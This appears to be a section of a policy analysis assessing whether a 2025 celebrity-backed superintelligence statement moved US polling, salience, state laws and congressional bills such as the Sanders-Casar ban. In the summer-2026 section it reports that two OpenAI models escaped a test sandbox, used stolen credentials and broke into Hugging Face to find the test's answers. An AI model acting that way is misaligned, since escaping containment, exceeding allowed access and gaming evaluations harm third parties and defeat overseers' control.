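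Pollsters who were not campaigning on the issue also found a preference for milder measures. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30, offered four options for the pace of development. Thirty percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety, and 47 percent wanted them to slow down. The same month, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) concluded that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. If Data for Progress had offered a slowdown as an option, many of the 68 percent who backed the pause and ban might have preferred it.

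Comparing different polls can also produce a false decline. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026), from May, cites an Economist/YouGov poll in which 71 percent thought AI was moving too fast. Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), from October, gives a figure of 64 percent from the Associated Press and NORC. Americans are unlikely to have become less worried about AI over a summer in which AI agents broke into another company's computers, so the gap more likely comes from different firms using different samples. Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reports that over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI, which likewise can't be compared with the 64 percent figure from 2025.

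Poll results vary most on fear of extinction. In autumn 2026, Quinnipiac found 73 percent at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports a survey by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos in which 33 percent saw a high risk of human extinction. The two results are compatible, since a person can be concerned without rating the risk as high. But in March 2025 YouGov had found 37 percent concerned about the end of the human race, and a campaigner could compare that with Quinnipiac's 73 percent to claim that fear had doubled.

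### Questions that pollsters repeated

Changes in opinion can be measured reliably only when the same organization repeats the same question. Quinnipiac asks whether AI will do more good or more harm in people's day-to-day lives. In April 2025, 44 percent expected more harm and 38 percent more good. By September 2026, 53 percent expected more harm and 34 percent more good.

Most of that change had happened by the spring. Quinnipiac University Poll reported in March 2026 that views were souring, and in September it described the result as little changed since March. The 2025 statement came roughly in the middle of the period when opinion moved, so the timing is consistent with the statement having had an effect, but equally consistent with anything else from those eleven months having had one, including people's own experience of chatbots at work. Views about AI in daily life are also a poor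 gauge of fears about superintelligence, because someone could believe a warning of extinction and still expect AI to save her an hour a week in the meantime.

Older polling series show that worry about AI had been growing for years. Daily Kos' *Where do people fit into an AI future?* (2025) cites a Pew survey in which 50 percent of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, up 13 points since 2021. The article appeared within weeks of the statement, so nearly all of that rise must have come before the statement. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* (December 2025) reports that 63 percent of registered voters were extremely or very worried about AI, up 7 points in two years.

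The Fox figures also show roughly which groups became more worried. Worry rose by 13 points among both liberals and voters under 30, by 11 among independents and by 10 among Democrats. Since the overall increase was 7 points, the increase among Republicans must have been smaller. If Bannon's and Beck's signatures had driven the change, one would expect worry to have grown most among Republicans, though the two men signed late in the two-year period.

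The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania came closest to testing whether opinion changed in the months after the letters. It surveyed about 1,300 adults in February and March 2026, when the Pro-Human AI Declaration appeared, and about as many from June 16 to July 19. *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports that views of AI's effect on the country and demand for regulation were statistically unchanged.

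| Share saying government has done too little to regulate AI | February–March 2026 | June–July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All adults | 65% | 68% |
| Democrats | 77% | 80% |
| Independents | 61% | 61% |
| Republicans | 53% | 58% |

The party figures come from Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026). Republican opinion shifted most, as the institute had hoped when it recruited conservatives. But with about 510 Republicans in each survey, a five-point difference could easily be due to chance. No pollster seems to have separated out the most relevant groups, such as *War Room* listeners or evangelicals whose pastors admire Moore.

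The same surveys show that opinion on AI can change quickly. Opposition to new data centers nearby rose from 49 to 61 percent in those four months. People can see a data center in their own town, and it can use their water and raise their electricity bills. Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026) cites Data for Progress surveys in which the share of voters expecting AI to hurt the economy rose nine points between December 2025 and February 2026, to 46 percent. Annenberg's method could have detected a large shift in support for regulation, but there wasn't one.

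These series count against the view that celebrities trivialized the danger in the eyes of the general public. Worry rose or held steady in all of them, and none shows people taking AI less seriously after October 2025. They provide less evidence about trust. Quinnipiac found that 74 percent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, but nobody appears to have asked repeatedly whether people trust the campaigners. A national poll would also not detect a loss of respect among a few hundred legislators and their staff.

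### How much voters care

Support for limits on AI barely changed, but the issue became more important to voters. Blue Rose Research, Democratic pollster David Shor's firm, ranks 39 issues by their importance to voters. In January, it placed AI 29th, based on 8,559 interviews, and found that AI had gained more importance over the past year than any other issue (Blue Rose Research, 2026). Gizmodo later reported in *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* that AI had passed guns, climate change and abortion.

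In the autumn Shor ranked AI 22nd, about level with crime, in posts that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes on his blog, thezvi. Shor also wrote that AI's salience had risen as much in the past week as in the previous year. That year included the launch of the 2025 statement, the declaration, the institute's campaign and a summer of incidents. If Shor's measure is sound, the statement itself must have added little to AI's salience.

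Even the rank of 22nd overstates how much voters care about superintelligence, because people who rank AI as important may be thinking of something else. Shor found that 80 percent of voters thought AI was likely to cause widespread job losses, and 64 percent thought it could threaten humanity's survival. In the Associated Press poll, a truck driver from Minnesota mentioned *The Terminator*, but his main worry was a line of driverless trucks on Interstate 35.

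People can also believe AI is dangerous without treating it as a priority. The online magazine The Argument found that a quarter of voters thought AI could drive humanity extinct but did not rank it as an important issue. Only 6 percent put AI among their top two issues. A famous signer ought to help with that quarter, since they already accept the warning and need only a reason to act on it.

Getting people to act may be harder than getting them to notice. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, a study covering several countries, tested political narratives about the economic effects of AI and automation. The narratives shifted people's policy preferences in the expected directions, but made them less willing to mobilize politically and less supportive of extreme petitions. The researchers think this helps to explain why politicians hesitate to campaign on AI. Warnings about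 extinction might work differently from these economic narratives, but campaigners can't assume that the people they persuade will also take political action.

### The summer of 2026

Events between July and September 2026 gave Americans reasons to worry about AI that did not depend on any celebrity. In July, two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face while taking a cybersecurity test. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes OpenAI's disclosure that the models escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability, reached the internet and used stolen credentials to enter Hugging Face's systems, looking for the test's answers. Hugging Face had detected and contained the intrusion before OpenAI connected it to its own testing.

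The employees' statement *Pacing the Frontier* followed on July 28. Its signers included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They asked for the means to slow down if AI systems began designing their successors faster than people could understand or control them, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause".

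Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8, accusing both it and OpenAI, his former employer, of "gambling with our lives". Other researchers publicly backed him. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, thought the risk from present models was low but put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10 percent. Four days after the resignation, Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that called for the industry to slow down.

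These events came so close together that nobody can say exactly how much each one raised the issue's salience, though the dates rule out some explanations. Data for Progress published its poll the day after Coxon resigned, so his warning can't explain much of the 68 percent. Annenberg finished its summer interviews before OpenAI admitted its part in the breach, so the stable opinion it found dates from a calmer period. Quinnipiac interviewed people after all of these events and still found little change in what they expected from AI in daily life.

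Mowshowitz signed the 2025 statement but attributes politicians' new interest to the Hugging Face breach and to Coxon, whose resignation he calls a tipping point. Nate Soares, who also signed, said he used to fight for lawmakers' attention. After the resignation, he had arranged to meet one representative in Washington, and about six came to ask questions such as "How much time do we have?"

A defender of the letters could reply that they had a delayed effect. A congressman who had seen Bannon and Rice on the same list might have found it easier to speak up once agents were breaking into companies, and a worried engineer might have felt less alone. This is plausible and fits the institute's hope of creating common knowledge, but it is very hard to test, because an effect that appears only during a crisis looks just like an effect of the crisis. The best evidence would be a legislator or an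 employee saying that the list had emboldened them.

### State laws

California's law on frontier models, SB 53, predates the 2025 statement. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. Senator Wiener wrote both bills. SB 53 makes the largest developers publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk and report serious safety incidents, and it protects employees who warn of danger. It does not require the outside audits or the shutdown capability that SB 1047 would have required.

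After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics for recommendations on frontier models, and Wiener rewrote SB 53 to follow them. The Hollywood letter could also have contributed to the law, though less directly, since it came a year earlier and some of its signers had promised to return. Evidence of this would be entertainers' names among the bill's registered supporters or in the letters that reached Newsom's office in 2025.

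New York's legislature passed a comparable law, the RAISE Act, in June 2025, again before the statement. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, so the statement could have influenced her decision but not the legislature's vote. In 2026, New York and Texas paused permits for large data centers, a subject the statement does not mention.

A better example of a Republican working with the statement's organizers is Florida Governor Ron DeSantis, who in March 2026 directed state agencies to join the Future of Life Institute in training crisis counselors and setting up a form for reporting harm from AI companion apps. The institute had evidently become acceptable to a conservative governor, perhaps partly because of its conservative recruits. But the project concerns families and chatbots, an area where the two parties already disagreed little.

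### Washington

Bannon and Beck may have swayed some of Donald Trump's supporters, but they did not win over Trump. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that he said of superintelligence, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in," at the United Nations General Assembly on September 22, 2026. He may not have known what the term means. He had just ordered his government to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" because he thought "artificial" made it sound fake.

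A week later, Trump met technology leaders at the White House, where six companies signed a voluntary accord. Trump, who has called warnings about AI a "hoax", described the accord as a "constitution" under which the companies would police themselves. The Pulse of NH reported that the meeting followed warnings from tech leaders and did not mention a celebrity campaign. Self-policing leaves the companies free to build superintelligence if they think it wise, which is nearly the opposite of what the 2025 signers had demanded.

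Congress was more receptive. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* mentions that ten House members from both parties urged their leaders in September to speed up pending AI bills, citing agents that had escaped controlled environments. A Senate subcommittee held a hearing on rogue agents, and the witnesses included Daniel Kokotajlo and the heads of METR and Apollo Research, two organizations that test AI systems. An observer whom Mowshowitz quotes found the senators well informed about the Hugging Face breach. One senator asked whether Congress should simply ban AI systems from improving themselves. The observer was plainly delighted, so he may have been too generous to the senators.

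The bill that follows most directly from the 2025 demand comes from Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who caucuses with the Democrats, and Representative Greg Casar of Texas, chair of the Congressional Progressive Caucus. Sanders announced it on September 3, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called him the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. The sponsors published the details on September 23.

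Sanders and Casar's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* goes further than the 2025 statement in almost every respect. It would ban superintelligence permanently, while the statement's signers asked for a prohibition that could end. It would also pause advanced AI until a new cabinet-level agency had set rules for it. The agency would monitor frontier systems and oversee the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. A company that broke the ban could be dissolved, and a person could face up to 20 years in prison. The United States would seek agreements and use export controls to stop superintelligence elsewhere.

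The bill's definition is also broader than the statement's, which requires AI to outperform all humans. The bill would cover systems that "match or exceed" human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. That is closer to AGI than to superintelligence, and on the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI's president said that the company's new model might already qualify as AGI. The bill could therefore ban a product already on sale, though some signers may have wanted to ban only a distant technology.

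The bill's promoters don't seem to have relied on celebrities. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports endorsements from AI company employees and experts, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind. According to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026), Sanders' office justified the bill by citing recent incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and the companies' promises to stop if their systems became unsafe. Mowshowitz says that Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* had already convinced Casar of the danger of extinction.

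A photograph in Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) is the one sign of a link with the cross-party coalition. It shows Sanders speaking on September 15 at the Pro-Human Assembly, a Washington conference on AI legislation whose name suggests a connection with the declaration's backers. He had already announced the bill by then, so the idea for it cannot have come from the conference.

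In November, after the midterm elections, Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona joined the call for a ban. According to Common Dreams, she asked how many more "engineers and scientists" at AI companies would have to warn Congress, and Sanders cited Geoffrey Hinton. Hinton had signed the 2025 statement, but Sanders quoted him as a scientist who had estimated the danger, and could have done so without any letter. Sanders now wanted the "new Democratic majority" to pass the ban. Trump could still veto it, and an override would need many Republican votes for a bill whose two original sponsors are both progressives.
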